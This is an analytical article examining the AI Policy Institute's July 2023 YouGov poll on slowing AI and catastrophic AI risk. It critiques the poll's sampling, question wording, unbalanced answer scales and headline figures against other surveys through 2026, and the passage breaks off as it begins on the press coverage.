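# The AI Policy Institute's July 2023 poll on slowing AI and the risk of catastrophe

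## The institute and how the survey was done

On 9 August 2023 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a new American think tank, announced its launch with an opinion poll. It had commissioned YouGov to survey 1,001 US voters about artificial intelligence. AIPI's launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, reported that 72% of them preferred to slow AI development down and that more than 80% thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event (the figure is 83% in the opening line and 86% in the list of findings). AIPI also reported that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), based on numbers AIPI had shared exclusively with the news site, reported that 56% supported regulation by a federal agency and 14% opposed it.

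OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following February it had 100 million monthly users, according to the Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. The same month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. More than 33,000 people signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another nonprofit, published a one-sentence signed statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. AIPI asked voters about both ideas in July.

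### Who commissioned the poll, and why

Daniel Colson, AIPI's co-founder and executive director, had previously co-founded two start-ups, Reserve, which offered financial services in countries with high inflation, and CampusPA, which sold personal assistance. According to his biography on the funding site Manifund, Reserve's backers included the investor Peter Thiel and Sam Altman, who was OpenAI's chief executive when the poll came out. Colson had spent the rest of his career on research, in fields AIPI listed as theoretical sociology, history, military theory and catastrophic risk. He helped the writer Samo Burja with *Great Founder Theory*, a book-length manuscript on sociology, and at the time of the launch he was studying how AI weapons would affect military strategy.

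In its launch release, AIPI complained that the field lacked an organization to "gauge and shape public opinion" on AI and recommend legislation, and said it would fill that role. It would focus on policies to prevent catastrophe and extinction, whereas much of the public discussion had been about jobs. It planned frequent surveys to establish itself as an expert with lawmakers and help it "pressure lawmakers to take action". It also conceded that voters cared less about AI at that point than about other political topics, because the new tools had so far had only moderate effects.

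In its release, AIPI described its core mission as "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI and wants regulation. It therefore had a position on public opinion before the first interview. Zach Stein-Perlman accordingly labeled the poll as the work of "a pro-caution advocacy organization" in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue of polls that he compiled and that was updated until January 2024.

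The numbers are still usable, because YouGov did the interviewing and AIPI had no control over who answered. A sponsor's influence is more likely to show in the questions and in which answers make the headline. YouGov lets its clients decide whether and how to publish their results. In August 2023, AIPI announced its research and its pressure on lawmakers as parts of a single plan. AIPI now describes itself on its website as "an independent research organization", and Colson lobbies through a separate nonprofit, the AI Policy Network.

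### From an opt-in panel to 1,001 voters

YouGov ran the survey online and in English from 18 to 21 July 2023. The respondents came from an opt-in panel, a group of people who have signed up to take surveys. Any adult living in the United States can join the panel. According to YouGov's *Methodology*, the company recruits panelists through advertising and partnerships with websites, and rewards them with points they can exchange for small amounts of money.

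Other pollsters start from a random sample. Ten days after AIPI's fieldwork ended, Pew Research Center (2023) began a survey on AI with 11,201 adults from a panel it recruits by sampling home addresses at random, which gives nearly every adult in the country some chance of being included. YouGov's panel includes only people who chose to sign up, so the company has to make its samples resemble the population by other means.

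The first is matching. For its regular tracking surveys, YouGov draws a random target sample from the American Community Survey, a very large Census Bureau survey, so that the target has the right mix of ages, races, education levels and regions. Then, for each person in the target, it looks for the available panelist who most resembles them. That person might be a 52-year-old white woman in the Midwest who has a college degree and is registered to vote. In a methodology statement for another client's poll, YouGov (2024) describes the resulting respondents as having "the same measured characteristics" as the target sample.

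Weighting then corrects any imbalances left after matching. If college graduates make up 40% of the respondents but 36% of the electorate, each graduate's answers count as 0.9 of a person's, and everyone else's count for slightly more than one. YouGov adjusts for several characteristics at once. For the 2024 poll, it combined the respondents with the target population and used a regression on age, gender, race and education to estimate how likely each kind of person was to be included. It grouped people by that estimate and weighted the respondents so that each group had the same share as in the target population. It then adjusted the weights again to match the 2020 presidential vote and the demographic benchmarks.

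Those are YouGov's general methods. AIPI did not explain in its release how its own poll was weighted, but the market research company EMARKETER did when it charted one of the results. EMARKETER's *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023) lists gender, age, race or ethnicity, education and region as the weighting variables, with targets from two Census Bureau surveys, voter registration lists and the 2020 presidential vote.

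This method works only if people on the panel think much like people of the same age, education and voting record who never joined it. YouGov acknowledges that weighting "cannot account for characteristics not included in weighting". In a poll about AI, the obvious concern is that panelists may differ in their familiarity with technology. In a technical note on matching, YouGov (2026) gives computer experience as an example of something it cannot match on, since every panelist has some. It is hard to know which way this biases the results. People who take surveys on their phones for points may be more relaxed about AI than the average voter, in which case the poll would understate public worry, but that is a guess.

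Descriptions of the sample also differ. AIPI called it a sample of "voters", while The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* uses "registered voters", which fits with the use of registration lists in the weighting. The terms differ slightly because some registered voters don't vote. Either way, the poll excludes non-citizens and unregistered adults, while Pew's covers adults in general. That difference alone could account for a gap of a few points between the two polls.

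### What the margin of error covers

AIPI gave a margin of error of ±3.3 percentage points, and EMARKETER adds that this is at 95% confidence. The margin reflects chance differences between samples. If a pollster repeated the survey many times with new samples, about 95 in 100 results would fall within 3.3 points of the figure for the whole population.

If a share p of a simple random sample of n people give some answer, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Pollsters usually quote the largest margin, which occurs when p is one half. For 1,001 people, that is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,001), or about 3.1 percentage points.

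AIPI's margin of error is slightly larger because weighting makes some answers count for more than others, so the results depend more heavily on fewer people and vary more by chance. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the sampling variance. The margin grows with the square root of the variance, so the design effect implied here is (3.3 ÷ 3.1)², or about 1.13. Dividing 1,001 by that gives an effective sample of a little over 880, meaning the weighted poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of that size.

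This is a small loss of precision. YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023), a survey of 1,000 adult citizens a month later, reported a margin of ±3.6 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.35. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters from June 2026, reported ±4.2 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.85 and an effective sample of roughly 545. The comparison is rough because pollsters do not all calculate the margin in the same way. Still, sampling error is not a serious weakness of the 2023 poll. The margin narrows as a result moves away from 50%, and with 880 effective respondents it is about ±3.0 points for a result of 72% and ±2.3 for one of 86%, so chance could not have made a minority view look like either majority.

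Results for each party are less precise. AIPI emphasized the agreement between Democrats and Republicans, 75% and 78% of whom, respectively, thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. If each party made up about a third of the effective sample, or some 290 people, the margin of error for either one could be as wide as ±5.8 points, and the margin for the difference between them would be about ±7. So there might well be no real difference between the parties, as AIPI's talk of consensus implies, but the data would also fit Republicans being more worried by ten points or Democrats by four.

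The formula does not account for the wording of the questions, which YouGov lists among the errors outside the margin, along with differences in who is willing to take surveys and respondents' wish to look good. Two YouGov polls from that spring, both in AI Impacts' catalogue, suggest how large such effects can be. In a survey dated 3 April 2023, YouGov showed 20,810 people a message in favor of a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, then asked whether they supported one, and 69% did. In a follow-up dated 11 April, which put modified questions to 1,000 citizens, 58% did. The samples differed too, so wording may not account for all eleven points. But chance would normally move a result from 20,810 people by less than a point, and one from 1,000 people by three or four.

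### What AIPI published

The launch release contained selected percentages and a short note on the fieldwork. AIPI left out the question wording, the question order and the weighting, as press releases often do, so a journalist working only from the release could not have known what voters were responding to. AIPI also linked to two fuller documents, the toplines and the crosstabs. Toplines give the wording of each question and the overall percentage for each answer, and crosstabs break the answers down by group, such as party or age.

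Stein-Perlman recorded the key phrases of the questions, along with the percentages, in AI Impacts' catalogue. He also noted which questions came after "brief arguments", meaning that respondents had read short cases for the options before choosing. A bigger gap is that the catalogue does not give the order of the questions. AIPI asked respondents how concerned they were about seven possible risks from AI, of which the hacking of personal data worried the most people, at 81%. If that list came before the question on slowing AI down, voters had just been thinking about what could go wrong when they answered it.

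AIPI asked the policy questions in the same interviews but saved the results for a second release, which it had promised for Friday 11 August. It led with the finding that 76% of respondents wanted AI-generated images to carry proof of their origin, and also reported majorities for several stricter measures. The table gives the results as AI Impacts recorded them.

| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Brief arguments first |
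|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of computer origin in all AI-generated images | 76% | 9% | Yes |
| Advanced models must demonstrate safety before release | 65% | 11% | Yes |
| Licenses, safety evaluations and independent audits for advanced models | 64% | 13% | Yes |
| International regulation of military AI | 60% | 17% | Yes |
| Regulation of the supply chain for specialized chips | 56% | 18% | Yes |
| Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% | Not marked |

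Opposition to every proposal was low, and at least 15% of voters took neither side on each one. The 64% is somewhat hard to interpret because that question combined three measures. A voter who liked independent audits but disliked licenses could give only one answer, and there is no way to tell how many such voters there were. AIPI did not include the chip question in its list of findings.

The pause drew the least support of the six. It is also the only one that AI Impacts does not mark as following arguments, so the way AIPI asked may partly explain the gap. In its release, AIPI said that about half of voters backed a legally mandated pause "on AI research", with Republicans in favor by two to one. The question had asked about *advanced* AI research, and a pause limited to that is close to what the open letter had requested. Without the word "advanced", AIPI's description covers the whole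 field.

AIPI also changed its wording elsewhere. In the launch release, it argued that politicians had an incentive to support "AI slowdown policies" because a majority favored slowing down. In the second release, it changed the phrase in the same sentence to "responsible AI policies".

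## The 72% result: what voters were asked about slowing AI

AIPI's headline figure of 72% came from one of four questions it asked about slowing AI. Support ranged from 49% to 82% depending on the question. The table uses the percentages in AI Impacts' catalogue, and the "Neither" column is 100% minus the other responses.

| Question | For slowing | Against | Neither | Brief arguments first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
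| "We should go slowly and deliberately" or "We should speed up development" | 82% | 8% | 10% | Yes |
| "Slow down the development and deployment" of AI, or "more quickly develop and deploy" it | 72% | 12% | 16% | Not marked |
| It would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed" (agree or disagree) | 62% | 26% | 12% | Not marked |
| "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" (support or oppose) | 49% | 25% | 26% | Not marked |

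The 33-point spread among the four results must come from what each question proposed, how AIPI worded it and what respondents had read just before. Chance differences between samples cannot explain it, because all four results come from the same sample.

### Where "72% to 8%" came from

In its launch release, AIPI reported that 72% of voters preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. These figures are in different rows of the table, which pairs 72% with 12% and 82% with 8%. AIPI seems to have taken the two figures from different questions.

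The release's wording also supports this. AIPI wrote in the opening line that 72% wanted to slow AI "development and usage", which is close to "development and deployment" in the second question. It described the 8% in the list of findings as people who "prefer speeding development up", which is close to the option 8% chose in the first question, "We should speed up development".

The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* instead put the result at 82% to 8%. So did Humanist Perspectives' *AI's Moment is Here. Let's Get it Right* (2023), which printed it in quotation marks as AIPI's own finding. The quotation is almost identical to a sentence in AIPI's release, but has 82% where the release has 72%. AIPI may have first circulated 82% to 8%, with both figures from the same question, then changed the first to fit the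 plainer question without updating the second.

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that surveys Americans about AI, repeated the 72% to 8% result and added that a more detailed version of the question got 72% to 15%. No question about pace in AI Impacts' catalogue has 15% against slowing. All of this is inference that only the poll's toplines could settle, but both AI Impacts and the Sentience Institute report a version with 72% for slowing and more than 8% against.

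The error makes AIPI's case look stronger than it is, but the correct figures still support it. At 72% to 12%, six voters wanted slower development for each one who wanted it faster. The published figures of 72% to 8% raise that to nine. The 82% to 8% version has a different problem, because "go slowly" doesn't mean "slow down". A voter who thought AI companies were already being careful could have chosen "go slowly" without wanting any change.

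### Arguments before the question

AIPI's respondents read brief arguments before the question that produced the 82% result. AI Impacts does not indicate that any arguments came immediately before the 72% question, so any objection to showing arguments first applies to it only indirectly, through anything respondents had read earlier in the interview.

YouGov tested the effect of such arguments in the second of its two April 2023 polls on a pause. In the first, it quoted the open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking the question, and 69% were in favor. In the second, it randomly assigned the 1,000 respondents to one of three wordings. With no arguments, 57% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 22% opposed it (AI Impacts gives 58% and 23%). With the first poll's wording, 61% supported it and 19% opposed it. The third version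 added the critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous benefits, and 60% supported a pause while 20% opposed it. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, "at least for the wording tested".

Only about 330 people saw each version, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups is more than seven points. The test makes a very large effect unlikely but could easily have missed a five-point one. The original text, repeated word for word, came out eight points lower than the 69% in the first poll, so most of the drop between the polls was not caused by the change in wording. Chance may account for part of it, and so may the first poll's timing, soon after the letter, or YouGov's change to the order of the questions in the second.

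Two other surveys suggest that arguments matter more when the case for speed is concrete. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* describes a January 2024 poll of 1,000 US adults. Its question gave better lives and richer economies as reasons to speed up, and protection against safety risks and disruption to workers as reasons to slow down. On a seven-point scale, 47% chose the slower side, including 24% at the end of the scale. Another 24% chose the faster side, including 10% at the end, and 29% chose the midpoint.

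The midpoint cannot fully explain why 47% is so much lower than 72%. Among people who took a side, about two-thirds wanted AI to slow down in Verasight's poll, compared with 86% in AIPI's 72% to 12% question. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, got a result similar to Verasight's in March 2023, when 56% of 1,194 likely voters agreed with a message for slowing AI and 35% with a message against, according to AI Impacts. AI Impacts does not reproduce the arguments AIPI used, and a weak case for speed would have helped produce a result as lopsided as 82% to 8%.

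### The appeal of "slowly and deliberately"

"Deliberately" is a favorable word because it suggests that the people in charge are thinking about what they do. The other option, "speed up development", had no comparably favorable wording. This may partly explain the gap between the 82% and 72% results, though the two questions also differed in whether arguments came first.

Later polls that paired caution with an appealing phrase got similar results. For Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), the Harris Poll asked whether companies should create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, or develop it quickly, even if that led to mistakes. Slow development was preferred by 77%, and fast development by 23%. AIPI offered a similar choice in June 2024. According to Time, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach"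 to moving "as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

In both polls, most people turned down the fast option even though it came with a benefit, early breakthroughs in one and national leadership in the other. But hardly anyone favors mistakes, and "as fast as possible" is an extreme position. Someone who liked the current pace would have chosen the careful option in both polls and counted toward the 82% in AIPI's.

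### No answer for the current pace

Neither of AIPI's two either-or questions appears to have had a middle option such as "about the same pace". Public First (2023), a British polling firm, included one when it polled 2,052 US adults in March 2023. It asked them which view came closest to their own, given the potential risks and benefits of advanced AI. The most popular answer, at 39%, was to continue "around the same pace as we do now", while 33% wanted to slow development, 11% wanted to accelerate it and 16% did not know.

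The comparison with Public First's poll weakens the 72% result more than any other. If the same views had held in July, more than half of those who chose "slow down" in AIPI's poll would have picked something else from Public First's list. The shares in Public First's poll for slowing down and for keeping the same pace happen to total 72%, so its data would support a headline saying that 72% did not want AI to go faster.

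The timing makes that comparison a little unfair to AIPI. Public First finished its fieldwork on 19 March, five days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and three days before the Future of Life Institute published its open letter. Some people may have changed their minds during the four months of public argument before AIPI's poll. Public First also sampled all adults, not only voters.

The Sentience Institute's 2023 survey also offered a middle answer, and its results were more favorable to slowing AI. Asked about the pace of AI development, 49% of respondents said it was too fast, 30% said it was fine and 2.5% said it was too slow, while 19% were uncertain. They were judging the current pace rather than saying what should happen next, but probably few people who thought the pace was fine would want it slower.

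Public First also found that 43% of Republicans wanted to slow AI, compared with 29% of Democrats, whose most common answer was to keep the same pace (44%). AIPI presented concern about AI as broadly shared, and a middle option might have made that concern look more partisan.

AIPI's own poll shows signs of a middle group. While 26% of voters disagreed that stopping or significantly slowing AI progress would be a good thing, only 12% wanted faster development and deployment. So at least 14% rejected a significant slowdown without wanting to speed up. Neither option in the either-or question clearly fit these voters, and we can't tell how many of them chose "slow down".

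*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AIPI's report on its June 2026 poll, shows that support for restricting AI depends heavily on the alternative offered. Voters preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation, by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, support for the ban fell to 21%. Support for keeping out local data centers fell less, from 57% if they came with no AI-specific rules to 38% if they came with guardrails.

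In the 2026 report, AIPI read the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". The same reading fits the 72% well, since many of those voters may have been rejecting faster AI development.

### What "slow down" could mean

AIPI did not define slowing down. It could mean that companies take longer to train new systems, that they wait before releasing them, or that employers and schools are more careful about using them. The question covered "development and deployment" together, so a voter who disliked chatbots in customer service but had no objection to research had a reason to favor slowing down. AIPI's list of findings mentioned only development.

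The baseline for "slow down" was also vague. In the same poll, 77% expected AI progress over the next two years to be faster and 6% expected it to be slower. A voter who expected progress to speed up might have taken "slow down" to mean keeping the present speed.

Support fell when AIPI asked about more specific proposals, to 62% for stopping or significantly slowing progress and 49% for a legally enforced pause. The same voters answered each question, so at least 23% of the sample, nearly a third of the 72%, chose "slow down" but did not support the pause. Some of them may have disliked government enforcement or thought a pause went too far, and others may have been undecided, since 26% of voters took neither side on the pause.

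The 62% also comes from an agree-or-disagree statement. Such questions tend to inflate agreement, because some respondents agree with whatever they are asked. The Sentience Institute found that 71% supported regulation that slows AI development, yet 37% opposed it when asked about opposition instead. Those figures add up to 108%, which suggests that some people followed the direction of the question. The evidence is thin, however, because Humanist Perspectives reported 64% support in the same survey, which would bring the total down to 101%.

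AIPI's pause result is the easiest of the four to check against other polls from 2023. In April, Rethink Priorities, a research group, showed people messages on both sides and found 51% for a pause on AI research and 25% against, almost the same as AIPI's 49% to 25%. In June, YouGov found 56% for and 20% against a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, a milder proposal. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists another YouGov poll in which 80% supported a six-month pause, 58% of them strongly, which is hard to reconcile with the other results.

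In at least one survey, more people opposed than supported going further than a pause. Public First asked people to rate a ban on new AI research from 1 to 7, and 24% chose the "good idea" side of the scale while 48% chose the "bad idea" side. But support for a ban also depends on the wording. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 63% supported banning the development of smarter-than-human artificial general intelligence. A voter can easily support that ban and still want ordinary AI research to continue.

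### Support for speeding up

AIPI has a good reply to all these objections, which is that more respondents favored slowing AI than speeding it up in every version of the question. Public First's survey was the least favorable to slowing, but even there respondents preferred slowing AI to accelerating it by three to one. Verasight gave respondents an economic reason to prefer speed, and they still opposed it by about two to one. The share who wanted to go faster was 24% in Verasight's poll, 11% in Public First's, and 8% to 12% in AIPI's, depending on the question.

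Public opposition to faster AI development therefore did not depend on AIPI's wording. Majority support for *slower* development is a stronger claim, and it varied with the answers offered. A majority favored slowing when people had to choose between two directions, but not in the 2023 surveys that let them endorse the current pace. In the Sentience Institute's survey, support for slowing fell short of a majority by only about a point.

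### Polls on pace since 2023

A later poll that offered a middle option found that a majority of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the YouGov poll for The Economist, conducted from 29 May to 1 June 2026, 65% held this view, while 22% thought the pace was about right and 1% thought it was too slow. Majorities of Democrats (71%), independents (59%) and Republicans (66%) chose "too quickly".

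Fox News had used a two-way choice six months earlier. In its poll, 8 in 10 registered voters favored a careful approach to manage potential risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Fox drew its 1,001 respondents at random from a national voter file, so a result near AIPI's 82% does not require an opt-in panel, though it may still require a choice between "careful" and "rapid".

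The age patterns suggest that the two polls measured somewhat different things. In the Fox poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to want a slower pace. But in the Economist/YouGov poll, 28% of adults under 45 thought the current pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. Rivalry with China may have led some older voters to choose the fast option in the Fox poll even if they found the pace of AI alarming.

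Worry about the pace of AI may have risen between the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey (49%) and YouGov's 2026 poll (65%), given how much AI changed in that time. But the 16-point difference is not a reliable measure of any rise, because the two organizations used different questions and samples. YouGov's own results also fell by six points within a month, from the 71% who said "too fast" in answer to a similar question on 9–11 May 2026.

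Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites an Ipsos poll from March 2026 in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. That is close to the 62% who agreed with AIPI's statement in 2023, but AIPI's statement included stopping AI progress, so the similar numbers are not evidence that opinion stayed the same. Measuring a trend would require asking comparable samples the same question in both years.

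## The catastrophe result: what "over 80%" adds up

In its launch release, AIPI gave two figures for the share of voters who believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, 83% and 86%. According to AI Impacts' catalogue, 28% of voters thought such an event extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely, which adds up to the higher figure. Another 7% thought it not at all likely, and the remaining 7% were presumably unsure.

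Rounding does not explain the 83%. Even if it had added half a point to each of the three percentages, the true total would be 84.5%. AIPI's home page still showed 83% in November 2026, next to the 82% to 8% version of the slowdown result. The error was probably a slip, since the lower figure makes AIPI's finding look slightly weaker. AIPI's choice of which percentages to add together to reach 86% is a larger problem.

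### An unbalanced scale

The 86% is the sum of several answers on an unbalanced scale, which offered three degrees of "likely" and only one way to disagree. A voter who thought an AI catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening would probably call it unlikely in conversation. But "not at all likely" doesn't describe a 10% chance, so the closest answer was "somewhat likely", and AIPI counted everyone who chose that as believing in the risk. AI Impacts may have left an answer such as "not very likely" out of its catalogue, but few people could have chosen it, because the listed answers cover 93% of voters.

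The Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at the University of Oxford, had used a balanced scale five years earlier. GovAI (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov in June 2018 and asked how likely various global risks were to happen within ten years. The questionnaire in *Appendix B* lists seven answers with a range for each, three on either side of "equally likely as unlikely". "Somewhat likely" meant a 60–80% chance, and a one-in-ten chance counted as "unlikely". GovAI also asked separately how bad the effects would be, from minimal to catastrophic. According to AI Impacts, AI ranked around last among the 15 risks, though the survey took place four years before ChatGPT.

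### A catastrophe of any size, at any time

Voters in the AIPI poll rated the statement "AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event", which does not define "catastrophic". A voter who pictured a two-day power cut and one who pictured human extinction could both have answered "very likely".

The statement had no time limit either, and YouGov's results suggest that the time frame can change answers a lot. In the smaller of its two April 2023 polls, 18% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next decade, from any cause, and 51% said the same of the next thousand years.

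The word "could" also makes the results harder to interpret, because the answers already measured likelihood. A voter who was certain that such an accident was possible, but did not expect one, might reasonably have said it was extremely likely that AI *could* cause one.

The word "accidentally" has the opposite effect, since it excludes deliberate use of AI by terrorists or hostile governments. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Brian O'Neill said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. If that was also true in 2023, AIPI might have found even more agreement without "accidentally", although some voters probably paid little attention to the word.

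### The stricter count

AIPI can reply that a stricter count still gives a majority. The lack of a "not very likely" option matters most for the 33% who chose "somewhat likely". Another 53% of voters thought a catastrophe was extremely or very likely, and someone who considered it improbable had little reason to pick either answer when "somewhat likely" was available. The margin of error on that 53% is about 3.3 points, so the true share could be slightly under half. Only 7% of voters ruled a catastrophe out.

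Other pollsters asked quite different questions that year and also found majorities concerned about AI. AI Impacts lists a Monmouth phone survey from January in which 55% were worried about AI as an existential threat and 44% were not. In May, 61% told Reuters/Ipsos that uncontrollable effects of AI could put humankind's future at risk. That same month, 54% told Quinnipiac that AI posed a danger to humanity, while 31% said it would benefit humanity.

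AIPI could have announced that more than half of voters thought an AI catastrophe was very or extremely likely. That finding would have been more alarming than "over 80%", despite the smaller number, and would not have depended on the weakest answer included in that total.

### From "concerned" to "believe"

AIPI also asked voters how concerned they were that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The answers were 24% extremely concerned, 19% very, 33% somewhat and 18% not at all. The first three add up to 76%, which AIPI reported as the share of voters who believed AI "could eventually pose a threat" to human existence. This presented a result about worry as one about belief. The Washington Examiner described these voters as worried, which was closer to the question, while The Hill, like AIPI, wrote that they "thought" AI could pose a threat.

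People can fear an outcome without expecting it. Most homeowners who buy fire insurance don't think their house will burn down, but they are concerned because a fire would be so bad. Extinction would be far worse, so even a small chance of it could justify concern. Rethink Priorities noted that respondents to a similar YouGov question in April 2023 might be reporting how probable they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt about it. When Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, 72% said only a little or not at all.

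AIPI's sentence is defensible if taken literally. "Could eventually pose a threat" is a weak claim that nearly everyone concerned about the threat would accept. Many unconcerned people would accept it too, since only 10% of citizens told YouGov in April that it was impossible for AI to end the human race. But readers may take "believe" to mean that three-quarters of voters expect something terrible to happen.

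The unbalanced scale had a larger effect here than the change of verb. In the larger of its April polls, YouGov (2023) asked people how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question on 20 November. Both polls used a balanced scale. In the table, AIPI's "not sure" figure is 100% minus the total of its other answers.

| Answer | YouGov, April 2023 | AIPI, July 2023 | YouGov, November 2023 |
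|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely concerned | Not offered | 24% | Not offered |
| Very concerned | 19% | 19% | 18% |
| Somewhat concerned | 27% | 33% | 25% |
| Not very concerned | 23% | None recorded | 24% |
| Not at all concerned | 17% | 18% | 23% |
| Not sure | 13% | 6% | 11% |
| **Total concerned** | **46%** | **76%** | **43%** |

Almost the same share chose "not at all concerned" in YouGov's April poll and AIPI's July poll. AIPI's total is 30 points higher than YouGov's, which is about the size of YouGov's "not very concerned" group (23%) plus the 7-point drop in "not sure". Concern is unlikely to have really surged, because the surge would have had to appear by July and vanish by November.

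Still, the missing answer cannot fully explain the difference. If YouGov's "not very concerned" group had all moved to "somewhat", the share choosing the top answers would have been about the same in both polls. Instead, 43% of AIPI's voters were extremely or very concerned, compared with 19% who were very concerned in YouGov's April poll. Some people may choose an answer as much by its position in the list as by its wording, and AIPI's other questions about risks may also have raised concern. But 43% is not a majority, so the extinction result fails the stricter count, which the catastrophe result passes.

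### Asking how likely extinction is

In a smaller poll in April, YouGov asked about both concern and likelihood. 46% of respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race, and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. The two measures were much further apart for some other threats. For example, 62% thought an act of God was a likely cause of human extinction, but only 42% were concerned about it. The two-point gap for AI suggests that asking about concern did not by itself make the numbers high.

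The same poll showed that naming a cause raises concern. Before mentioning any specific threat, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. That is lower than the 46% for AI alone and the 66% for nuclear weapons, although the general question covers every cause. In a later YouGov survey, 41% were concerned about *any* technology ending the human race, again slightly fewer than YouGov usually finds for AI.

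Estimates fell sharply when Rethink Priorities added time limits. In its April 2023 survey of 2,444 adults, it estimated that 9% of the population thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The most common answer was "not at all likely". People might have hidden their fears to avoid seeming foolish, so Rethink Priorities also asked them to guess what percentage of others thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 10 years. The median guess was 13%, not far above the 9% who thought so themselves.

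In June, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults to estimate the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26% and the median 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. A minority pulled the mean up by giving very high numbers. An estimated 13% of the population would answer exactly zero. Rethink Priorities warned that a single summary figure could mislead.

Public First got a median of 1% for the next hundred years, a slightly longer period. Its respondents chose from six options, of which 1% was the third-lowest, and a list like that makes small answers seem normal in a way that asking people to come up with a number themselves does not. AI Impacts called results of this kind "striking but misleading" and argued that the public's true estimate must be well below 15%, because people rank several other risks above AI. In Rethink Priorities' April survey,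 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war.

Most people likely had no settled probability in mind before a pollster asked. Even so, none of these surveys suggests that a majority expected AI to cause human extinction.

### Agreement with the CAIS statement

AIPI's result on the CAIS statement is easier to defend, because AIPI quoted the text to voters and reported how many agreed with it. In its poll, 70% agreed and 11% disagreed. Six weeks earlier, Rethink Priorities had found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed, and YouGov had found 55% and 18%.

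All three organizations used the same sentence, so the differences must come from something else, such as who was polled or which questions came first. Agreement and disagreement each varied by 15 points, but a majority agreed in every survey.

People can agree with the CAIS statement without thinking that extinction is likely. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could still want governments to reduce it. The age patterns also suggest that fearing extinction is separate from wanting to make preventing it a priority. In YouGov's April poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Yet Rethink Priorities estimated that people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the CAIS statement, though most of them still agreed with it. It also cautioned that people who agree may not support specific policies to make AI risk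 a comparable priority to pandemics or nuclear weapons.

### Extinction polls since 2023

AI systems became far more capable over the next three years, but concern about extinction did not rise much in YouGov's polls. YouGov (2025) reported that 37% were concerned in March 2025 and 43% in June. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 citizens between 31 March and 2 April, 45% were concerned (18% very and 27% somewhat), almost the same as in April 2023. Far more people, 63%, were very concerned about misleading deepfakes.

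AI also remained well down the list of possible causes of extinction. When YouGov (2025) asked people in August to choose up to three of the most likely causes, 16% included AI and 55% included nuclear war. Climate change, pandemics and asteroids also ranked above AI. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

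Two polls from September 2026 produced totals closer to AIPI's. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents in another poll saw a moderate risk. Concern may have grown since the spring, but different questions could also explain the higher numbers.

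The agreement between the parties that AIPI emphasized has weakened. In 2023, YouGov also found little difference by ideology, with 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The parties also differ on AI's risks more generally. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called those risks very serious.

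## How the press, researchers and campaigners received the poll

### The first day's coverage

AIPI gave the results first to Axios, which published them on 9 August 2023 under a headline about Americans distrusting "AI giants". The first figure in the article was the 82% who did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. The slowdown and catastrophe results came further down, in a list. Axios introduced AIPI as a new think tank focused on AI, and mentioned only in the last sentence that it "favors a cautious approach to AI deployment".

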